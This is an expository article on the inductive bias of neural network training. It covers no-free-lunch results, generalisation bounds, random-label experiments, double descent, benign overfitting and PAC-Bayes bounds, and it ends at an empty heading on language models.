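# The inductive bias of neural network training: what trained networks prefer to learn, and why

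## What inductive bias is and what training a network involves

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning system prefer one hypothesis over another when both fit its training data equally well. A hypothesis here is a particular function from inputs to outputs, such as one that maps the pixels of a photograph to the word "cat" or a patient's blood values to a diagnosis. Past data alone never determine what a function should output for an input nobody has recorded, so any system that makes predictions must rely on something besides the data. The designers of many older methods wrote down their assumptions in advance, but a neural network's assumptions emerge from its structure, its starting point and its training procedure, and researchers have to work them out afterwards.

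Tom Mitchell gave inductive bias its standard meaning in a 1980 technical report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. He defined a bias as any reason, apart from agreement with the observed examples, for choosing one generalisation over another. In a 1995 survey, Gordon and desJardins distinguished representational bias, which determines the hypotheses a system can express, from procedural bias, which determines how it searches among them. Bias in this sense doesn't imply prejudice or error. Saying that a network "prefers" a solution means only that training tends to reach it.

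### Networks, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is a list of numbers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum, and passes every result through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output of one layer is the input to the next. The whole network is a function f(x; w), where x is the input and w is all the weights together, and changing w changes the function.

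A network needs the nonlinearity because two layers without it are equivalent to one, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Their combined output, W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), is again a weighted sum plus a constant. The architecture consists of the number of layers, their widths and the pattern of connections, and the designer normally fixes it before training.

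Training requires a loss function, which measures how wrong a single prediction is. For a numerical target y and a prediction ŷ, a common choice is ½(ŷ − y)². A computer can calculate the average loss over the training examples, L(w), for any weights w. But the user cares about the average loss over fresh examples from the same source, which nobody can calculate exactly because the source is unknown. Theorists call the first average the empirical risk and the second the population risk. In practice, people report the training error, measured on the examples used in training, and the test error, measured on examples held back. Generalisation means predicting well on data not used in training.

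A function's error rate on held-back examples is a trustworthy estimate of its true error rate because a large gap between the two is unlikely. For a fixed function and N independently drawn test examples, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a gap larger than ε to at most 2e^(−2ε²N) (Abu-Mostafa, Magdon-Ismail and Lin, 2012, *Learning From Data*). With 10,000 test examples and a tolerance of two percentage points, that chance is below one in a thousand. The guarantee does not cover the training error, because it requires that nobody used the examples to choose the function.

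Gradient descent usually starts from random weights and repeats one step:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

The gradient ∇L(w) lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. The minus sign moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and η, the step size or learning rate, scales the move. For example, suppose a model with one weight predicts wx and is trained on a single example, x = 2 with target 6. The loss is ½(2w − 6)² and its gradient is 2(2w − 6). From w = 0 with η = 0.1, the weight moves to 1.2, then to 1.92, and on towards 3, where the loss is zero. Each step leaves 60% of the remaining distance to 3. With η above 0.5, each step overshoots 3 and lands further away than it started, so the weight diverges.

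Computing the gradient over millions of examples for every step would be slow. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch of examples, so each step is fast but slightly inaccurate. Most training today uses SGD or a relative such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately.

A model's hypothesis space is the set of all functions it can represent, and training picks one of them. If that function fits every training example exactly, including any with wrong labels, it interpolates the data. A network with more weights than it needs to interpolate the data is overparameterised, and many settings of its weights reach zero loss. In the one-weight model, only w = 3 fits. If we replace w with a sum of two weights, u + v, every pair with u + v = 3 fits. All those pairs compute the same function, so the extra weight is harmless. In a large network, however,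 some solutions compute functions that agree on the training examples but differ on other inputs. Large networks can interpolate even randomly assigned labels, so a perfect fit is not by itself evidence that training has found a pattern.

### Eight inputs and 256 functions

Abu-Mostafa and colleagues use a small example to show how little the training data determine. The input is three binary digits, so there are 2³ = 8 possible inputs. A function assigns 0 or 1 to each input, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. Each correct output the learner sees halves the number of functions that still fit, so after it has seen the outputs for five of the eight inputs, 8 functions remain.

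| Input | Label seen | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | f₄ | f₅ | f₆ | f₇ | f₈ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | ? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | ? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
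| 111 | ? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Several of the eight have a natural description. The function f₁ outputs 1 when exactly one digit is 1, and f₂ outputs 1 when the number of 1s is odd. Chan (2020), in *Is Learning Feasible?*, a lecture at Purdue University, compares these two rules, which agree on every input except 111. The function f₈ outputs 1 if the first digit is 1 or the other two differ. This rule is also reasonable, but it contradicts f₁ on all three unseen rows.

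On each unseen row, four of the eight surviving functions output 0 and four output 1, so a vote among them is always tied. Whatever the learner answers for the three rows, one of the eight functions agrees with it on all three rows, three agree on two rows, three agree on one, and one agrees on none. The average is one and a half rows out of three, the same as for coin tosses, even if the learner chooses f₂ for its elegance.

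People run into the same difficulty with number puzzles. In *Feasibility of Learning*, a lecture built on the same table, Lin asks what (7, 2, 5) gives if (5, 3, 2) gives 151022. The puzzle's designer had 143547 in mind (7 × 2, then 7 × 5, then the sum of those products minus 2), but Lin says there is no correct answer.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem extends this count to learning in general. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert showed that for any two learning algorithms, as many target functions favour the one as favour the other, provided the measure is the rate of wrong labels on inputs outside the training set. With two classes, and with equal weight on every possible target, every algorithm gets half of the unseen inputs right on average. The result even covers cross-validation, the standard practice of holding out part of the data and keeping whichever method predicts it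 best. On this average, cross-validation does no better than keeping the method that predicts worst. (The choice of loss matters here: for squared loss, Wolpert found that some algorithms do beat others on average.)

How alarming this is depends on whether giving all targets equal weight is justified. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) explains that if all targets are equally likely, the training data don't change the probability of any label at an unseen input. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, therefore treat the uniform weighting as an assumption that learning is impossible, and they see no reason to accept it. They still hold that every algorithm that draws conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where another such algorithm does well. This weaker statement doesn't require averaging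 over targets.

Wolpert, who proved the theorem, does not recommend the uniform weighting either. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he calls it a tool and emphasizes a companion result, that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the actual distribution of problems. He is stricter than his critics in arguing that the non-uniformity of the real world does not justify any particular algorithm, because a non-uniform world could just as easily suit a different one. The two sides disagree about which of them has to justify its position, but they agree that an algorithm working from data alone must have an inductive bias, and that its success depends on whether that bias suits the problems it is applied to.

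### Ruling functions out and ranking them

One kind of bias is a restriction, which removes functions from the hypothesis space. A restriction can help when it removes wrong answers, but it can also remove every right one. Suppose the learner in the three-digit problem may use only a perceptron, which compares a single weighted sum with a threshold. A perceptron can represent 104 of the 256 functions, but none of the eight survivors. It separates its two outputs with a plane, and here 000 and 011 would have to lie on one side, with 001 and 010 on the other. The midpoint of two points on the same side also lies on that side, but both pairs have the same midpoint, (0, ½, ½), which cannot lie on both sides.

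A soft preference keeps every function available but ranks them. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) uses a high-order polynomial as its running example. The loss is a term for the fit to the data plus a penalty Σγʲwⱼ², where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is greater than 1. Coefficients on higher powers of x are therefore penalized more than coefficients of the same size on lower powers.

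Fitting a cubic to the three points (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) shows how the penalty works. Every cubic of the form (1 − c)x + cx³ passes through all three points and predicts 2 + 6c at x = 2. Restricting the model to straight lines forces c = 0, so the prediction is 2. The penalty instead allows any c but favors the cubic that minimizes γ(1 − c)² + γ³c², which has c = 1/(1 + γ²). If γ = 1, all powers are penalized equally and the preferred cubic predicts 5. The prediction drops to 3.2 with γ = 2 and to about 2.06 with γ = 10. Wilson says, more simply, that the model chooses the straight line when the data lie on one, but with this few points it only comes close.

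If we add a fourth point, (2, 8), only the pure cubic, c = 1, fits all four. A weakly penalised model can still fit them closely, but a model limited to straight lines cannot. Wilson ran a larger version of this comparison with data from three functions of differing complexity. At every training set size, a penalised polynomial of order 15 did at least as well as an unpenalised polynomial of order 15 and a polynomial of order 2. Wilson concludes that hard restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. Polynomials are an easy test for such a general claim, but there is some support from networks for molecules, where a soft preference for rotational symmetry often did as well as building the symmetry in.

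### Priors, posteriors and Kolmogorov complexity

A prior is the standard way to express a ranking of hypotheses in probability theory. It gives each hypothesis a weight before the data arrive, and the weights sum to one. To get the posterior, which gives the weights after the data, we multiply each prior weight by the probability that the hypothesis assigns to the observed data, then rescale the results to sum to one.

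In the three-digit problem, equal priors of 1/256 become equal posteriors of 1/8 on the functions that fit the five observed rows, and every unseen row stays at fifty-fifty. If the odd-number rule f₂ instead starts with ten times the weight of any other function, the probability that input 111 has label 1 is about 52% before any data. After the same five rows, f₂ has a posterior of 10/17 and each of the other seven remaining functions has 1/17. The probability rises to 13/17, or about 76%, so under this prior the observed rows do carry information about an unseen one.

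A popular choice is to give simple hypotheses more weight, which requires a measure of simplicity. One such measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that produces an object. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a program that prints a record of a million coin tosses would probably have to be about a million bits long. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers compress the object and use the compressed size plus the size of the decompressor as an upper bound.

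This measure also helps explain the no-free-lunch theorem. Of all strings of a given length, at most one in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself. The theorem weights all targets equally, so nearly all the weight falls on targets that have no short description. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) compressed the labels of real image and tabular datasets and found most of them far more compressible than random labels. They also report that neural networks are biased towards low complexity.

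### Where a network's bias comes from

A neural network's preferences come from the parts of its training set-up, since engineers do not normally write a prior over functions into it. The most visible part is the architecture. A convolutional network, a long-standing design for images, applies the same small filter at every position, so it responds to a shifted edge much as it did to the original. This mostly restricts which functions the network can compute. Architecture also favours some functions over others, because far more settings of the weights compute some functions than others. Random weights therefore produce a very uneven spread of functions, an effect that *Deep lifts* (2026) traces to experiments by Valle-Pérez and colleagues in 2019. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) says that the architecture determines the class of functions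 and the optimiser selects one of them. This is a useful first approximation, but it leaves out the uneven spread.

The initial weights matter because gradient descent moves in small steps from its starting point. Two runs that differ only in their random initial weights can reach different functions with the same training loss, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) treats how this influence fades as a question about inductive bias. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps, also affects which function is learned. SGD and Adam can start from identical weights and fit the same data exactly with different functions. Implicit bias is the part of the inductive bias that comes from the optimiser, without any penalty in the loss.

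Step size and noise can exclude solutions that the loss alone would allow. In the one-weight example above, the curvature of the loss is 4 and a step size of 0.1 converges. If the curvature were above 20, each step of the same size would move the weight further from the minimum. The noise in SGD from randomly chosen batches also changes the path the weights take.

Data belongs in this list even though the definition compares hypotheses that fit the same data. The examples determine which hypotheses fit equally well, and they shape the gradients that lead training to one of them. If every cow in a collection of photographs stands on grass, a detector of cows and a detector of grass fit equally well.

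These contributions are hard to measure separately. The work on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, used only one family of architectures because controlled comparisons between architectures are hard. Changing the architecture usually also changes the number of weights, the scale of the starting weights and the range of workable step sizes.

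## Why the size of the hypothesis space does not predict generalisation

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to the training error, because training uses the same examples to choose the function. The classical solution, called uniform convergence, is to bound the gap between training error and true error for every function in the hypothesis space at once, so that the bound holds for whichever function training picks. The bound gets looser as the space gets richer, and for large neural networks it is too loose to be useful, even though these networks do generalise.

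### What the classical bounds predict

The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible way. The perceptron from the three-digit problem has VC dimension 4. It can give the inputs 000, 001, 010 and 100 all 16 labellings, but no five points allow all 32. For a class of VC dimension d and n training examples, with high probability,

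true error ≤ training error + O(√(d log n / n)).

A guarantee of this kind holds regardless of where the data comes from if and only if the VC dimension is finite, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*. The VC dimension can differ from the number of parameters; for example, the curves sin(αx) have one parameter, α, but an infinite VC dimension.

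Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit coin tosses on the inputs actually in hand:

R̂ₙ(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ],

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the functions output ±1, a value of 1 means that some function in the class matches any sequence of tosses. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error is at most the training error plus 2R̂ₙ(H) + 3√(log(2/δ)/2n).

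A class that can fit any labels on the n training inputs has a Rademacher complexity of 1 and a VC dimension of at least n, so both bounds exceed 1. An error rate can never exceed 1, so the bounds are still true but rule nothing out. The prediction that such a class will generalise badly doesn't follow from the bounds. Statisticians added it as a rule of thumb, and a standard textbook warned that a model with zero training error will typically do poorly on new data.

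### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether successful image networks belong to such a class. They trained each network twice with the same training settings, once on the true labels and once on random labels.

On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, a small Inception network with about 1.65 million weights fitted the true labels perfectly and got 85.75% of the test images right. It also fitted random labels perfectly, but its test accuracy was then 9.78%, which is chance. When only some of the labels were random, the network still fitted the whole training set, and the test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels increased. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2%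 of the random labels. Networks could even fit labels to images made of Gaussian noise.

Explicit regularisation, meaning any technique added to discourage overfitting, did not explain the difference. The ImageNet network still fitted 91% of the random labels when trained with weight decay and dropout. When it was trained on true labels without any explicit regularisation, its test accuracy fell from 77.8% to 59.8%, but this was still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

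Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with only 2n + d weights can fit any targets on n distinct points in d dimensions. The construction is short:

1. Choose a direction a (d weights) along which the points project to n different positions, and sort them: x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ.
2. Give each of n hidden units a threshold bⱼ (n weights), so that b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ and so on. Unit j outputs max(x − bⱼ, 0), which is zero on every point before the j-th.
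3. Choose the output weights (the last n) one at a time. The first point activates only the first unit, so it fixes w₁. The second point then fixes w₂, and so on to the end.

For example, take points at 1, 2 and 3 with thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 and targets 1, 0 and 1. The output weights are 2, −6 and 10. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, 2n + d is about 102,000, a small fraction of the number of weights in the Inception network. The theorem proves only that suitable weights exist. The experiments showed that SGD finds weights that fit random labels, and that this takes only modestly longer than fitting the true ones.

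Both runs used the same architecture, number of weights and optimiser, so a measure that depends only on those has the same value for the network that generalises and the one that does not. Even if SGD reaches only a small part of the hypothesis space, that part has to include functions that fit random labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues add an argument about noise. If even the best possible predictor is wrong at a rate q, a function with zero training error has a gap of at least q, so no valid bound on the gap can fall below q, however much data there is.

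A network trained on random labels does more than memorise them. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, a 2020 follow-up, found that the network's weights align with the principal components of the images, the directions in which the images vary most. This alignment explains why pre-training on random labels can help a network learn a later task.

### Keeping only the functions that training finds

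A better reply is to let the class also depend on the data source, discarding every function that SGD never picks when the examples come from, say, real photographs. Nagarajan and Kolter (*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, 2019) took this idea to its limit and found that it can still fail.

They began with existing bounds that use norms of the weights instead of the parameter count. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one example at a time. As the number of training examples m grew, the test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), but the bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68, so they do not explain why the networks improved with more data. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

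The proof uses a linear classifier whose inputs have two parts. The first part is 2yu, where y is the label (±1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m, with m the number of training examples. The second part is Gaussian noise in D dimensions, with D much larger than m and variance 32/D in each dimension. One gradient step from zero gives the weights w₁ = 2mu on the first part and w₂ = Σyᵢzᵢ on the second, where zᵢ is the noise in example i.

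The first part contributes 4 towards the correct answer on every example. On a training example, w₂ contains that example's own noise, which adds about 32. On a fresh example, the noise contributes about zero, give or take 1 if D is a thousand times m, so the classifier is nearly always right. But reversing the sign of the noise in every training example changes the total to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets all of them wrong.

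The reversed set is exactly as likely as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric. A uniform bound can exclude an unlikely fraction δ of training sets, but it must exclude the same sets for every function, and here each function has a different bad set. The bound must therefore cover at least one function together with its own bad set, where the gap is nearly 1, even though every function left in the class has a tiny true error.

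Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. The test error fell as the training set grew. But when they moved each training point onto the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points. They conjecture that SGD finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny distortions around the training points, where random test points almost never fall.

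The result applies only to two-sided bounds, which also forbid a training error far above the true error, and it leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation. Both examples are artificial. Still, they show that we may not get a useful uniform bound even if we know exactly which functions an algorithm returns and that all of them are good.

### Double descent in linear regression

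Linear regression shows what can happen as a hypothesis space grows past the point of fitting everything. Fit p weights to n examples by least squares, with independent standard Gaussian features and noise of variance σ² in the targets. A standard calculation gives the average squared error that the noise causes on a fresh input:

- σ²p/(n − p − 1), if p is at most n − 2;
- σ²n/(p − n − 1), if p is at least n + 2 and we choose the exact fit with the smallest weights.

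With n = 100, in units of σ²:

| Parameters p | 50 | 90 | 98 | 102 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error caused by noise | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 100 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

When a linear model has fewer weights (p) than training points (n), each added weight lets it fit more of the noise. At p = n, exactly one set of weights fits every training point, whether or not it generalises well. Some combination of features will barely vary across the training set, and the model needs very large weights on that combination to fit the noise.

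A single training example is enough to show this. Suppose it has one feature, equal to 0.1, and its target is 1, all of it noise. The only exact fit has weight 10, so it predicts 10 for a new input with feature 1. If we add a second feature, equal to 1 on the training example, there are infinitely many exact fits, and the smallest has weights of about 0.1 and 0.99. It predicts about 1.1 for a new input with both features equal to 1. When p > n, something other than the data must therefore determine which exact fit is learned. Gradient descent started at zero converges to the smallest one, as the section on optimisers explains.

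The same formulas show that extra data can increase the error. At p = 110, going from 50 examples to 100 raises the error from 0.85σ² to 11σ², because it brings the number of examples close to p, where the error peaks.

Noise causes only part of the error. With 1,000 equally scaled features and 100 examples, the smallest exact fit also misses about 90% of the signal, because it spreads the weight over every feature. A large p helps only if the signal lies in features that can represent it with small weights. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, show this with Legendre polynomials, a standard family with one polynomial of each degree. In the usual scaling, high-degree polynomials are smaller on average, so they need larger weights to contribute as much (about 4.6 times larger at degree 10 than for a constant). The smallest exact fit therefore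 favours low-degree polynomials.

Lavie and colleagues varied the strength of this preference while fitting three target functions. When p was below n, the preference had no effect and the choice of p mattered a great deal. When p was above n, the preference mattered, but a wide range of strengths did well, as did any sufficiently large p.

### From regression to networks

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, named this curve double descent and reported it in several kinds of model. Their first example was a two-layer network with random, fixed first-layer weights, trained on 10,000 MNIST digits. The test error followed the classical U-shape, peaked at 10,000 features, where the classifier was useless, and then fell below the bottom of the U. The size of the fitted weights also peaked at 10,000 features. Belkin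 and colleagues argue that a larger class contains more functions that fit the data exactly, so the smallest of these functions is smaller and smoother.

They then trained both layers of ordinary networks on 4,000 digits. Each digit has ten outputs to fit, so the peak came near 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. The match with regression is only qualitative, because nobody can compute the smallest fit for such a network and SGD may not find it.

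The phenomenon was already known, and *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, a 2020 note, lists related work going back to 1989. In *Deep Double Descent* (2020), Nakkiran and colleagues found double descent across many modern architectures and tasks, both as networks grow and as a single network trains for longer. The effect was stronger when more labels were wrong.

Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, studied double descent over the course of training. They gave 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and trained fully connected networks of three sizes. The largest learned the correctly labelled images in its first 100 passes through the data. It then learned the wrong labels, and its test loss rose until about pass 7,000, then fell again. The two smaller networks eventually fit the training data about as well, but had no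 second descent in a million passes.

### Is the second descent an artefact of counting?

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) argues that some double descent curves come from joining two different graphs. Belkin and colleagues had also reported double descent in decision trees. They added leaves to one tree until it fitted the data, and then averaged more and more full-sized trees, because a single tree can't usefully grow further. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. With the number of trees fixed, the curve of error against leaves was U-shaped or L-shaped, and adding trees only lowered the error. They could move or remove the peak by switching earlier from adding leaves to adding trees.

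In linear regression, it is harder to see that extra parameters have a different effect once the number of features p exceeds the number of training examples n. When p > n, the exact fit with the smallest coefficient norm is provably the same as an ordinary least-squares fit to n features, which are combinations of the original p chosen without using the targets. Adding parameters beyond p = n only improves those n combinations.

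They also propose a better way to count parameters. Trees, boosting and regression all predict with a weighted sum of the training targets, Σsᵢ(x)yᵢ, where sᵢ(x) is the weight on the i-th target. The effective number of parameters is n, the number of training examples, times the average of Σsᵢ(x)² over the test inputs. For example, a method that averages the k nearest examples has n/k effective parameters. When test error is plotted against this number, the double descent curves for all three methods become U-shaped.

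This is a convincing case against the raw parameter count, though part of the agreement follows from how the effective number is defined. Noise in the targets gives a prediction the variance σ²Σsᵢ(x)², so for regression the effective number is the error caused by noise, multiplied by n/σ². In the table above, it is 100 times each entry. The effective number also belongs to a particular fitted predictor on particular inputs, so it does not show that the size of the class predicts generalisation. Curth and colleagues deliberately left out deep networks.

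### When fitting noise does harm

Double descent compares models of different sizes on the same data. One can also fix the method and ask how much harm fitted noise does as the data grow. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, sort methods by where their expected error ends up as n goes to infinity:

| Overfitting | Squared error tends to | Error rate with K classes tends to | Examples |
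|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | the best possible | the best possible | some kernel smoothers |
| Tempered | a worse but finite value | a value between the best and chance | nearest neighbour, networks trained to fit every label |
| Catastrophic | infinity | chance, 1 − 1/K | regression with p = n, Gaussian kernel |

The nearest-neighbour rule copies the target of the closest training example, including its noise. Its excess squared error approaches the noise variance σ² as the training set grows, so its overfitting is tempered.

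*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett et al., 2020) shows when the smallest exact fit is benign. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. For the directions after the first k, define two effective counts, rₖ = (Σλᵢ)/λₖ₊₁ and Rₖ = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², with the sums running over i > k. Take the smallest k at which rₖ exceeds a fixed multiple of n, the number of training examples. The fit is benign if r₀/n, k/n and n/Rₖ all go to zero. This means that the total variance must be concentrated enough to estimate the signal from n examples, and that far more than n weak directions must have similar variances. The fit then spreads the noise across those weak directions, where it has little effect on predictions for new inputs.

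These conditions are demanding. Most proofs of benign overfitting assume that the number of dimensions grows with the data, often faster than n, but Mallinar and colleagues point out that a real task has a fixed dimension. They studied kernel regression, which is linear regression on a fixed and usually infinite set of features. If the variances λᵢ fall off as i^(−α), with α > 1, the excess error of an exact fit approaches (α − 1)σ² as n grows, so the overfitting is tempered. For the Laplace kernel and the kernels of very wide ReLU networks, this excess error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d, where d is the input dimension, so tempered overfitting can look almost benign in high dimensions.

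Real networks were also tempered. Mallinar and colleagues trained a wide residual network to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, with a varying share of flipped labels. Flipping more labels raised the test error, and the extra error did not vanish as the training set grew. Networks were benign if training stopped before they had fitted the noise. Kubo and colleagues describe the final state of their largest network as benign overfitting, but they use the term loosely to mean good test performance after fitting wrong labels. Their results come from a single training-set size, so they can't show what value the error approaches as the training set grows without limit.

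### Are networks special?

Wilson argues that none of this is peculiar to neural networks, or very mysterious. His order-150 polynomial, with a heavier penalty on higher powers, gives sensible curves on both simple and complex data, and also fits pure noise perfectly. He repeats the noisy-label experiment with a Gaussian process, a method that puts a probability distribution directly on functions. The Gaussian process fitted CIFAR-10 with no training error at every level of label corruption, and its test accuracy declined gradually, much as the networks' had. A linear model with random features reproduced double descent. These models share a large hypothesis space and a soft preference for simple functions within it.

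Zhang and colleagues had already found something similar. They fitted MNIST exactly with an unregularised kernel method and got a test error of 1.2%. On CIFAR-10, however, a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels had a test error of 46%, against about 14% for the unregularised Inception network. Passing the images through 32,000 random convolutional filters first cut the kernel's error to 17%. Both kernel methods could fit any labels, so the improvement came from better features.

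Wilson puts learned features first among the things that set networks apart. A polynomial combines fixed functions of the input, while a network also adjusts the functions it combines. Two photographs of different faces turned at the same angle may have very different pixels, but a network trained to predict the angle can learn to represent them similarly. He also lists the breadth of tasks that one architecture can handle, and mode connectivity, which means that separately trained networks are often joined by paths of weights along which the training loss stays near zero, even though the functions along the path differ. He doesn't claim that any of these is strictly unique to networks.

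Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that a preference among exact fits must be why trained networks generalise, but they object to treating "simplicity" as the explanation. The classical theorems relate the capacity of a class to the generalisation gap without assuming anything about the task. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function, which also depends on the language used to describe it. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with norms. Preprocessing the MNIST images with wavelets raised the minimum norm of an exact fit from about 220 to 390, yet halved the test error.

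Wilson's answer relies on PAC-Bayes and countable-hypothesis bounds, which are looser the less likely the chosen function was under a prior, whatever the size of the class. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such a bound is tight only if the functions that fit the data are also likely under that prior, and whether they are depends on the data.

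## Error bounds that weigh hypotheses instead of counting them

The bounds in Wilson's answer rest on Hoeffding's inequality, as the classical ones do, but they share out the risk of failure differently. For a fixed function h and n examples, the one-sided form of the inequality limits the chance of a gap larger than ε to e^(−2nε²). Uniform convergence applies the same ε to every function in the class. The countable-hypothesis bound gives each function its own tolerance:

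1. Choose a prior P before seeing the data. (Its weights may sum to less than 1.)
2. Allow h to exceed its tolerance with probability δP(h). Setting e^(−2nε²) = δP(h) and solving for ε gives the tolerance √((log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ)/2n).
3. Add up these probabilities over all hypotheses. The total is at most δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis therefore satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n).

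The bound doesn't depend on the number of hypotheses, which may even be infinite, provided that we can list them one by one. Because the inequality holds for all of them at once, training may choose among them by any method. P doesn't have to match anyone's beliefs or the optimiser's preferences. As Wilson points out, an unsuitable P only makes the bound loose. However, the proof fails if someone chooses P after looking at the training data.

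### File size as a prior

We can get a convenient P from data compression. Suppose we store each hypothesis h as a file of L(h) bits, and no file is the beginning of another. Then the numbers 2^(−L(h)) sum to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality), so we can use them as the weights, and log 1/P(h) is L(h) log 2, or about 0.69 per bit. We can also use an ordinary compressed file of C bits if we add 2 log C to that term. We don't have to count the bits that describe the decompressor and the architecture, as long as we fix both in advance.

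A network that compresses to 10,000 bits after training on 60,000 examples has a penalty of √((6,931 + 3)/120,000), or about 0.24, at δ = 0.05. A training error of 1% then guarantees a true error below about 25%. Quadrupling the compressed size doubles the penalty. Beyond about 173,000 bits, or 2.9 bits per training example, the penalty exceeds 1 and the bound is useless. The small Inception network from the random-label experiments would have a penalty of 3.4 even at one bit per weight.

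The bound distinguishes real labels from random ones, which VC and Rademacher bounds cannot do. There are far fewer short files than possible sets of n labels, so for nearly every set of n coin-toss labels, any network that fits them needs a file of almost n bits. The penalty is then at least about √(log 2/2) = 0.59, which is worse than the 0.5 error rate of guessing. Real labels may allow a much shorter file. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights, although the best bounds for image classifiers come from training procedures heavily altered to make the network compressible.

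### PAC-Bayes and the first useful bound for a network

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC means "probably approximately correct") replace the single hypothesis with a probability distribution Q over hypotheses. The term log 1/P(h) becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which is the average of log(Q(h)/P(h)) under Q, and the bound gains a small term in log n.

For example, suppose P gives equal probability to 2²⁰ settings of the weights, and 2¹² of them fit the data equally well. Specifying one setting exactly takes 20 bits. If Q is spread evenly over all 2¹², the divergence is 8 bits, because we don't need to specify which of the 2¹² we mean. The saving matters more for real-valued weights, where an exact value would take infinitely many bits. If small changes to a weight don't worsen the fit, a rough value is enough.

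Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this saving to get the first useful bounds for networks with far more weights than training examples. (Langford and Caruana had used it in 2001 to get useful bounds for networks with two hidden units.) Dziugaite and Roy trained fully connected networks on 55,000 MNIST digits to tell 0–4 from 5–9. P was a Gaussian centred on the random initial weights. Q was a Gaussian with a separate variance for each weight. It started centred on the trained weights, and they adjusted it by gradient descent to minimise the bound.

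For six networks with between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights, the bounds on the error rate ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. The network with the 16.1% bound had 471,000 weights and a divergence of about 7,400 bits. With random labels, the divergence was roughly 40 times larger and the bound was vacuous, meaning no better than guessing.

These bounds are still loose. The networks drawn from Q had a test error of about 3.4%, and a held-out test set would certify nearly that figure with much less work. The guarantee also covers a randomised network, which draws fresh weights from Q for every prediction, rather than the original network that SGD produced, which had a test error of 1.3% to 1.8%.

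### Bounds for language models

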